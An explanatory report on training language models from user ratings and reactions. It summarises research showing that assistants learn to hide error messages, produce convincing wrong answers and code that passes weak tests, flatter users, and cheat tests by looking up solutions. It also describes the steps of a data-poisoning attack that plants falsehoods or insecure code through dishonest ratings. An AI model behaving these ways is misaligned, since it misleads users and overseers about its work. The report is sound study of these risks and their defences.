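Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RL does when the rater sees only part of what happened. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters compare the true values of two outputs. Lang and colleagues replaced each true value with the value the rater expects after seeing the evidence:

apparent value = sum over possible events of (rater's belief that they happened) × (their true value)

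When users can't see the outcome of the work, training on their feedback raises its apparent value, whether or not its true value rises. In one example, an assistant is meant to install graphics software and can suppress the error messages. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose the user values an untouched computer at 0, a failure with an error message at −4, and a hidden failure at −8, because nobody knows to repair it. If the user thinks a log with no error message means a hidden failure with probability p, and an untouched computer otherwise, they value that log at −8p. They therefore prefer it to an honest error message whenever p is below one half, and training on such preferences teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

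Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which a model sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, an assistant might print a long log that the user doesn't want, to show that an installation worked. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not actually the best, it must involve at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

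A developer could try to correct for what the rater could not see. Ordinary training did not produce the best behaviour in any of four small test cases, while training with an accurate model of the rater's beliefs produced it in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation looked the same to the user with or without error suppression, so the developer could not have learned how much the user minded the suppression, even from more ratings. Outside a test case, the developer would also have to know what each user believes.

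### Wrong answers that look right

Sometimes users have all the evidence but not enough time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RL affects people in this position. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge each model's work from before and after RL. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

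| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RL | Wrong answers accepted after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's ratings on the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. For programming, Wen and colleagues used a reward that imitated human ratings instead of using the ratings directly. In a pilot, people had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the task.

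The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program looked better to the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself.

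Someone who used one of these programs for a month would probably find faults that someone rating it after ten minutes would miss.

### Agents that work out of sight

The gap between what users see and what happened grows as agents take on longer tasks. Most feedback on Cursor's Composer arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours. Feedback would then be "less frequent but also crisper", because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

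Users can plausibly judge work by its outcome when the complete outcome is visible, as when a web page either loads or doesn't. This is less convincing when the result depends on choices made along the way. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records while analysing data. The analysis then describes a different population, but the chart may look normal. A user's approval of the chart would also count as approval of the decision to drop the records, which the user never saw.

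This problem can be measured in customer service. In the τ²-bench test, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database, which a program then checks. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 of these conversations without knowing the results. Of the conversations they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so their satisfaction was of almost no use in predicting success. One conversation received 4.6 out of 7 even though it broke off mid-task with nothing achieved.

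The same researchers found a weaker version of this in mathematics tutoring, where 38.7% of the conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 were incorrect.

### Nightly training for up to a year

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps training on reactions like these. On each simulated day, a small model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge decided which attempts were good. Overnight, the model trained on those attempts and on recent ones from earlier days, then started the next day's tasks. Kongsilp completed 127 runs, most lasting two weeks and some a year.

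Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well its purchases match 50 requests it never trains on. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started at about 13.

The simulated users were either plain or realistic. Plain users stated the result in a fixed sentence or said nothing. Realistic users might also be vague, move on without comment or politely give up, in words written by Google's Gemini model.

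| Judge | What it used | Users | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score | Plain | 63.2 |
| User's verdict | The type of reaction, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model itself, hearing the user | The same, plus the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| None, no training | – | Plain | 14.2 |
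| Separate reader, version 1 | The request and the user's reaction | Plain | 39.7 |
| Separate reader, version 2 | The same | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Separate reader, version 3 | The same | Realistic | 45.1 |

Each average covers five runs, except that one run crashed among those in which the model judged itself. Training on the true outcome gave a score of 62 or 63 with both kinds of user.

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then declined. Without the user's words, they averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two. Models given the user's words also declined: in five year-long runs, they peaked at about 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5, while a single run trained on the true outcome ended at 61. The user's verdict was accurate but rare, supplying at most seven examples in two weeks. Three of those five runs still reached 54 or more, and the other two barely improved.

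The separate reader was another small model, which Kongsilp trained beforehand to interpret reactions and then froze, so the shopping model's training could not change how the reader judged it. But the reader received only the user's side of the exchange, and the accuracy of its judgments depended on whether it could tell approval from politeness.

### Thanks for trying

Version 2 of the reader often failed at this. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the highest score, and the failed attempt became training data. Three of the five runs with this reader trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to a score of 3 or less, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

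Version 3 first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores only those that are. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. After two weeks, four of its five runs were between 53 and 60. The fifth learned from a single give-up on the first night and fell to 0. This was not an independent test, because Kongsilp built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's reply.

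The collapses were large partly because the skill was simple. Training on true outcomes taught the model little more than to complete a purchase, and collapsed models learned to stop doing so. Before training, the model completed a purchase on 19% of the test requests. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it did so on 99%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better.

Kongsilp pooled 97 two-week runs and found that those with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can supply only failures. The first night gives better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a separate reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28,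 and it never accepted any examples.

### Sincere thanks for failures

Kongsilp then moved version 3 to τ²-bench, where Gemini played a customer who could see the conversation but not the database. The reader interpreted these customers correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not do this, but the customer replied "C'est parfait".

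Over 30 days of training on customers' thanks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. The thanks don't explain the whole drop, because the same model fell to 13% when it trained on true outcomes. About three quarters of its correct examples came from airline tasks, and it got worse at the others. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference is clearer on airline tasks alone, where the model finished at 35% with true outcomes and 2% with thanks. The smaller model learned little from either kind of feedback and ended slightly higher with thanks.

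All the users were simulated, and larger models may judge themselves better. At a company with millions of users, one polite reply would also not dominate a night's training. More users would dilute occasional misreadings, but they would not correct for customers who sincerely thank the system because they cannot see that it failed, since most customers would be wrong in the same direction.

### Asking again later

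One remedy is to ask users for a rating after they know the consequences. Since waiting is slow, *RLHS* simulates the consequences instead. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises shoppers. During training, a model plays a shopper who chooses a product, learns, for example, whether the television has the 8K screen they needed, and only then rates the advice.

The researchers then tested two finished chatbots on 200 real people, who chose products in a simulated shop. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The benefit in the table is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. Regret reflects buyers' decisions to return the product.

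| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company could not have used the first ratings to tell which chatbot was better. The method works because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so raising false hopes no longer earns a better rating, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

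But this shop kept every product's features in a table, so the outcome was easy to supply. Simulation cannot show whether an agent actually cancelled a particular flight. The researchers also acknowledge that long chains of consequences would need a more elaborate method.

A more direct remedy is to show users the real result. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users rated agents that ordered food, sent messages and did similar jobs on copies of websites. Each user rated the agent when it delivered its work and again after seeing what had changed on the site. This remedy suits tasks whose results are visible soon after the work is done. If the results take weeks to appear, a product that updates its model every few hours will get ratings of a model it replaced long ago.

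### Leaving out unclear reactions

Version 3 of Kongsilp's reader also shows a drawback of abstaining. It accepted about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when attempts were judged by their true outcome, and it missed almost nine in ten of the model's successes. The four runs that had done well after two weeks fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their training examples were failures. Kongsilp does not know why. Judging by the true outcome but keeping only two examples a day would show whether having so few examples was the cause, but nobody has run that experiment.

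A large company can abstain more often. In *The Verification Horizon*, the labelling model marked 76.6% of developers' replies as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. The researchers used a variant of KTO to train a coding model on the work that drew a clear verdict, and trained it to imitate the rest. It solved 28.1% of the tasks on an internal test, compared with 14.8% for a model trained to imitate all the conversations regardless of verdict. On the public test SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 59.8% and 54.2%.

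This is better evidence of new ability than most results from noisy public chat logs. The users were senior software engineers, unusually well qualified to judge the work because they could read and run the code. *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers because they know what they intended. They can therefore judge whether a result is what they wanted, but they first have to find out what the result was. Abstaining when feedback is unclear does not solve this problem, since the airline customers' thanks were clear.

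### Checking the outcome directly

When a program can check the result, training can reward success directly. Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers, and the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

Even an imperfect check of an agent's work is better than relying on user satisfaction alone. Bodhwani and colleagues gave an AI judge the customer's goal and the record of the agent's actions. Of the conversations this judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 32.7% of those accepted by a judge that saw only the conversation and 40.2% of all conversations. The better-informed judge ranked a wide range of agents well. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, and developers often have to choose between versions that close.

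Automatic checks also miss problems. Sun and colleagues made 500 code changes that contradicted the software's documentation, such as replacing exact matching with matching by similar meaning. The existing tests passed every time. Models can also cheat on tests, for example by looking up the published solution. In one experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, the share of solutions obtained by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56% after the researchers filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the model worked.

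An automatic check may also measure the wrong goal. In one web task set by Li and colleagues, a cautious user wanted to confirm a price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the user gave it 5 out of 5, but the automatic checker recorded a failure because the original task was to send the offer. Stops that the user had asked for made up 11.2% of the cases in which agents lost points. A company needs the check to establish what the agent did, and the user to judge whether that was acceptable.

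For long tasks, users also need help finding the decisions worth checking. Sun and colleagues took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. They gave AI monitors the record up to that point and asked them to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. Organising the record into linked actions and evidence improved results for most of the eight models tested, but the best score for identifying the decision was only about 0.52 out of 1.

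## Can a small number of users change the model for everyone?

A small number of users can change the model for everyone, because a company that trains on ratings gets them from a minority of its users and serves the resulting model to all of them. This is usually unintentional, and happens because some people rate far more often than others, so their tastes count for more. Someone could also do it deliberately. Experiments on small models suggest that a few hundred dishonest ratings about one subject can change how a model answers questions on it.

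### Who gives ratings

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times in about 36,000 turns of conversation, or in 0.6% of turns. Ratings were more common on Meta's BlenderBot 3, but *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports that only 31% of its users rated anything.

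*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about feedback and found that daily users gave ratings more often. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly through AI forums, so these shares may not represent the people who rate ChatGPT.

The skew in language is clearer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and that 77% of the conversations were in English. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset drawn largely from the same website. English made up 76% of them, although only about 26% of internet users are English speakers. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Commercial chatbots may have more varied users, but their developers don't publish comparable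 figures for ratings. The companies' terms add a further skew by excluding most business customers.

A small group of users can supply most of the feedback if its members rate answers much more often than other users do. Suppose 100,000 people each receive one answer. 90,000 of them prefer plain answers, and 0.2% of this group leave a rating. The other 10,000 prefer effusive answers, and 4% of them leave one. The company gets 180 ratings from the majority and 400 from the minority, so 69% of its ratings favour a style that only 10% of users prefer. A group that makes up 10% of users supplies most of the ratings once it rates more than nine times as often as everyone else, and a group of 1% does so once it rates more than 99 times as often.

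### Correcting for silence

Ratings can make a model look better or worse than it is. In October 2024 about 76% of the thumbs ratings on Claude were positive, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the people who give them are a self-selected group. BlenderBot's ratings were almost evenly split. At the other extreme, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a product whose ratings implied a quality of 34% when its true quality was an estimated 83%. Morandi helped to devise the method behind that estimate, so it is not independent evidence, but a gap of this size is easy to produce:

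share of positive ratings = q · r₊ / (q · r₊ + (1 − q) · r₋)

Here q is the share of answers that satisfy the user, r₊ is the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and r₋ is the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If q is 83% and dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, the share of positive ratings falls to 34%.

Counting the positive and negative ratings gives the company only two equations for three unknowns. A good model with quiet, contented users can therefore receive the same ratings as a bad model. Morandi and Viswanathan address this by adding rough assumptions about how often each kind of user responds. They also group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations, not its share of ratings. In tests with simulated feedback, this estimate came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality,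 compared with 25 to 43 points for a plain average. Without the assumptions about response rates, their estimates were off by 22 to 33 points.

A company could use similar weights in training. In the example above, each rating from the quiet majority would count 20 times as much as one from the minority. But the company would first have to know which group each rater belonged to, and the weighting would also amplify careless or dishonest ratings from the majority.

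Raters also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models. The share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by 1.5 to 3.75 percentage points a month in every language with enough data. A developer who compares this year's ratings with last year's could easily mistake this shift for a decline in the model.

### Why behaviour is not a simple substitute

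Everyone who uses a product supplies behavioural feedback, but heavy users supply more. A developer who triggers 500 code suggestions a day supplies 100 times as much data as one who triggers five.

Feedback inferred from users' behavior is also harder to interpret. According to Nam and colleagues, acceptance rates suit autocompletion but not chat assistants, whose users often have nothing to accept. Whether people keep using a product is a more general measure, but it takes longer to observe and doesn't show why they stay or leave. Conversation length can also be misleading. At Google, conversations with negative remarks lasted about ten turns, compared with six for those with positive remarks and four for neutral ones, so treating length as a sign of interest would have rewarded the assistant for frustrating people.

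Users' replies are a partial remedy. A language model detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of the Google developers' turns, more than 13 times the share that had a thumbs rating. Its labels matched those of human readers on 75% of a checked sample. But about 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive, so the feedback in replies also comes mostly from people with a complaint.

### Tay and the hostile users of BlenderBot

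Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot on Twitter and other services, on 23 March 2016. It picked up new language from the people who talked to it, and in less than a day it was praising Hitler and posting abuse about feminists, CNN (2016) reported. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack. Some users had found that Tay would repeat anything they told it to, and others tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. Repeating a sentence on command requires no learning, so Tay is better evidence that hostile users arrive quickly than that they can retrain a model.

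BlenderBot 3 also attracted hostile users, with about 30% of participants trying to provoke it or sending it offensive messages. They rated it less often, liking 1.5% of its messages compared with 2.6% in ordinary conversations. Most of their ratings seemed sincere. Paid annotators judged 81% of the messages they liked to be good, compared with 92% of those liked in ordinary conversations. A developer who discards all feedback from such users therefore loses a good deal of honest feedback.

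In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. To find the dishonest raters, the researchers trained a classifier on some of the labels and looked for disagreements between its predictions and the other labels. They then discarded the suspicious labels, all the labels from users with too many disagreements, or both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate in per cent.

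| Users in the training data | No filter | Discard labels | Discard users | Both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Half give mostly false labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 8 |
| Half send only subtle abuse and label it safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 5 |

The combined filter, which judged users as well as individual labels, worked best against ordinary trolls and did little harm when everyone was honest. But when half the users were trolls, nearly half of the labels it discarded were correct. In the last row, every form of filtering made results worse. No honest user had labelled similar messages, so the classifier had learned nothing that contradicted the trolls.

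On real ratings from BlenderBot users, removing untrustworthy users raised the accuracy of Meta's reward model only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about a quarter as many judgments from paid annotators reached 88.8%, but it had an advantage because annotators had also supplied the correct answers for the test.

### Planting a falsehood

An attacker who rates answers on a subject that other users ignore resembles the trolls in the last row, who label only material that nobody else labels. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such attacker could insert false knowledge into a shared model. This is data poisoning, which means deliberately supplying bad training data. The attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers. They prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a chosen falsehood, then rated those answers good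 and the accurate ones bad.

Hillel and colleagues simulated 200 of these ratings, mixed them with 1,800 ordinary examples from public data, and used KTO to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the mixture. The rate at which the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one rose from 5% before training to as much as 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer checking only for a general decline would have missed the attack.

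Honest examples diluted the effect much less than one might expect. A hundred dishonest examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when honest examples outnumbered dishonest ones by 100 to 1. This is probably because the honest examples were about other things. A thumbs-up on a pasta recipe does not contradict a false report about the stock market. Williams and colleagues similarly suggested that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share.

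The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, and the model usually gave its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were dishonest, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code, where training with just 200 dishonest ratings led to 60% of the model's open-ended solutions containing the security flaw the attacker had promoted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing tendencies than to overturn facts it has learned. If so, coding assistants are more vulnerable than the trivia results imply.

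The attack works only if the company trains on ratings without checking the conversations behind them and enough of the attacker's ratings reach the training set. A company that samples one conversation in 100 would keep about two of the 200. Meta's procedure for hearts might offer less protection, because it raised the proportion of hearts and so favoured the examples an attacker would supply. The training method matters too. Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

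They also trained only small open models, directly on the ratings. Many companies first fit a reward model, which learns from all the ratings together and may not pick up an isolated false claim. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which poisoning human feedback took a possibly impractical amount of bad data. It leaves open whether this kind of training is as robust as it appears.

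As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of outsiders using ratings to plant a falsehood or a security flaw in a commercial language model. Tay is the nearest precedent, but it was a different kind of system. The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a planted falsehood would look much like any other chatbot error and outsiders cannot inspect the rating logs. In 2025, OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal when training GPT-4o, so at least one commercial product has met the attack's most basic condition. Hillel and colleagues informed major developers of their findings.

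### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from one person enter the training data. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 200 ratings has to run 40 accounts. A limit also reduces the accidental influence of heavy users, though it discards some feedback from people who rate often and carefully. To enforce it, the company has to tell users apart, which can conflict with privacy. Anthropic, for instance, removes the link to a user's identity before training on rated conversations, so it would have to apply any limit before that step.

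Trust scores like those of Ju and colleagues give less weight to users whose ratings look wrong. An attacker can earn trust by rating honestly at first, and an expert who correctly disagrees with most people may lose it. Speakers of rarely used languages also risk losing trust, because the system has few ratings to compare theirs with. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) says that a careless vote is often indistinguishable from an honest vote between two similar answers. It recommends looking at a user's votes as a whole or asking for written reasons, though requiring reasons would probably make ratings even scarcer.

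Developers can also filter by content, for example by discarding a rating when the user dictated most of the answer. This would remove much of Hillel and colleagues' attack, but it would also discard honest ratings of translations, edited drafts and role-play. Checking the facts in highly rated answers is more precise but more expensive. Morandi and Viswanathan's statistical correction does not protect against this attack because it assumes honest feedback. They call coordinated manipulation an open problem.

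Finally, a company can wait before it trains on ratings or releases the new model. This gives staff time to notice a burst of similar ratings and to compare the old and new models' answers on the subjects involved. However, the longer the company waits, the more outdated the model that users rated becomes.

Live training makes this last defence the hardest to use. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer leaves little time for people to investigate a suspicious pattern, and an attacker can see within hours whether an attempt has worked. Trust scores are also less useful, because new accounts may influence several updates before they have much of a history. Limits per user and automatic filters work at any speed, but if a limit applies only to each cycle, an attacker could stay under it and still contribute to every cycle. Frequent releases let a company withdraw a bad update quickly, but only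 after somebody notices it. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update three days after finishing the release. In that time, a model on Composer's schedule could go through 14 updates, each building on the one before.

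## What commercial pressures shape the use of this feedback?

Companies earn money from the same people whose feedback they train on. This gives them reason to collect as much feedback as possible, please users and, where income rises with use, keep them coming back. But customers can leave, sue or insist on correct work.

### Do more users make a better model?

A popular product collects more feedback, training on that feedback improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) applied this argument to generative AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) warns that this loop could leave a few companies with most of the market.

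How far a lead grows depends on two quantities. Let a be the percentage improvement in a model when its users increase by 1%, and b the percentage increase in users when the model improves by 1%. If a company gains 10% more users through a marketing campaign, the loop brings it another 10% × ab, then 10% × (ab)², and so on. If ab is below 1, the total is

final lead = 10% / (1 − ab)

A 10% lead grows to only about 11% if ab is 0.1, doubles to 20% if ab is 0.5, and keeps growing until something else stops it if ab is 1 or more. There appears to be no published estimate of ab for any chatbot.

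Early assessments implied that user feedback had low commercial value. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) judged its effects "relatively minor" beside the economies of scale in building the models. The British competition regulator took a similar view that year, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The regulator considered user data largely unusable at the time, though possibly important later, and found switching between models cheap and easy.

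The remark about unusable data is out of date, since OpenAI has trained on thumbs ratings and Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions every few hours. But the published gains from live training are still small, which suggests that *a* is low for users' reactions alone. It may be higher for the other data in users' logs.

### What SpaceX bought with Cursor

SpaceX made the most expensive bet on developer data so far. After absorbing xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, it obtained an option in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. In its May prospectus, SpaceX wrote that Cursor generates "valuable developer interaction data", including prompts, repeated attempts and decisions about software architecture. It expected this data to improve Grok. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic*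 (2026).

About 117 million people a month were already using Grok's features in March 2026, according to SpaceX's prospectus. Yet Grok lagged behind its rivals, especially at writing code, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*. A large audience on a social network evidently could not replace a smaller one of working programmers, so what users do with a product matters at least as much to the feedback loop as how many of them there are.

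The $60 billion price is a poor measure of the data's value, because Cursor was already raising money at a $50 billion valuation and had about $2.6 billion in annualised business revenue. Analysts also disagreed about what SpaceX was paying for. PitchBook (2026) listed Cursor's model, its "data flywheel" and its distribution. Morningstar's *SpaceX* emphasised the staff who would refine Grok for coding, and considered the deal roughly neutral in value. Semafor's *Musk acts fast, but can it last?* argued that Musk needed a platform on which Grok could work as an agent, as OpenAI had with Codex.

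Under its option, SpaceX could have declined to buy Cursor and instead paid $10 billion, of which $1.5 billion was a termination fee and $8.5 billion was for services. Tech Brew's *Deal or no deal* pointed out that SpaceX would still have kept any improvements to Grok. By June, Musk was claiming that newer versions of Grok had improved after training on "a lot" of Cursor data. SpaceX bought the company anyway, presumably because it wanted a continuing supply of data, or the product and the people, and not just one large batch of logs.

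The company that runs a code editor can see what developers do with each suggestion, but the company that supplies the model may not. Claude models handle a large share of Cursor's use, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, but Anthropic does not by default train on data it receives through its API. A developer that sells its model through another company's product therefore probably gives up much of the feedback, which is one reason to have its own coding product.

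### Where the loop breaks

Cursor's history counts against a strong version of the argument. Few companies had more feedback from programmers, but that feedback did not make up for Cursor's disadvantages. The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* reports that Cursor was losing customers to Anthropic's Claude Code and that a shortage of computing power had held back Cursor's models.

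The feedback loop can still operate when users can switch models easily. Easy switching raises b, because users move quickly to a better model, so its developer benefits from a lead sooner. But a rival that improves its model by other means can take those users away just as quickly, along with the feedback they would have supplied.

Rivals also have substitutes for user feedback. They can hire lawyers and programmers to judge answers, or generate coding tasks that a program can check, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5. They can also distill another company's model, which means training their own model on its outputs. This can pass on some of what the other company learned from its users. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November. One reason it gave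 was that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, and it linked to a report about xAI distilling OpenAI's models.

The withdrawal also showed that a company with users can lose its suppliers. The damage was probably limited, since Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's share of traffic at about 5%, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. A newcomer can also start with a capable model built by someone else, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. *AI and the Economy* treats such cheap access to AI as the main force against concentration.

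Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still overshadowed SpaceX's AI software in October, after the purchase. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion for the quarter, but most of this came from renting out computing capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, and far less came from using developer data to compete with them. Two months is too short to judge the acquisition, although Grok 4.5 had been trained on trillions of tokens from Cursor before the deal closed.

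### Do people prefer flattery?

If users like being told they are right, a company may sell more by telling them so. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether people like it in two experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The version they published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405.

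The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. In answers to general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. When Reddit users described a dispute in which the community had found them at fault, the models sided with them in 51% of cases. When given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved of the act 47% of the time.

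These rates leave out answers that took no explicit position. For general advice, a typical model gave only 885 scorable answers to 3,027 questions, so the rate covers less than a third of its answers. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

The experiments tested how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the Reddit community had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as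 either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table shows the difference that the approving version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
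| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the approving chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

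Participants did not reliably recognise flattery. They described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. They trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but the advice influenced them just as much. When a user mistakes agreement for an impartial opinion and gives a thumbs-up, it will therefore look to the developer like praise for good judgement.

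Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce it. Their experiments are weaker evidence for the claim about incentives than for the harm sycophancy does. The experiments had no neutral condition; the researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The chatbot that lost to the sycophantic one by half a point had been told to treat people's conduct as morally unacceptable, which many customers would presumably dislike. A chatbot that tactfully mentioned the other person's side might have lost by less, or not at all. The researchers also asked people whether they would come back, but did not observe whether they did.

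Developers can sell models that flatter less. Some of Anthropic's models did very well in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison, and Anthropic has still become one of the leading AI companies.

### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI learned in August 2025 how attached some customers were to a warm model. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. This version of GPT-4o didn't include the update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, but it was still more sycophantic than GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests. Users protested on Reddit and elsewhere. Some had built their work around the old model, while others wrote that they had lost a friend. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. A week later OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer too, and reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests.

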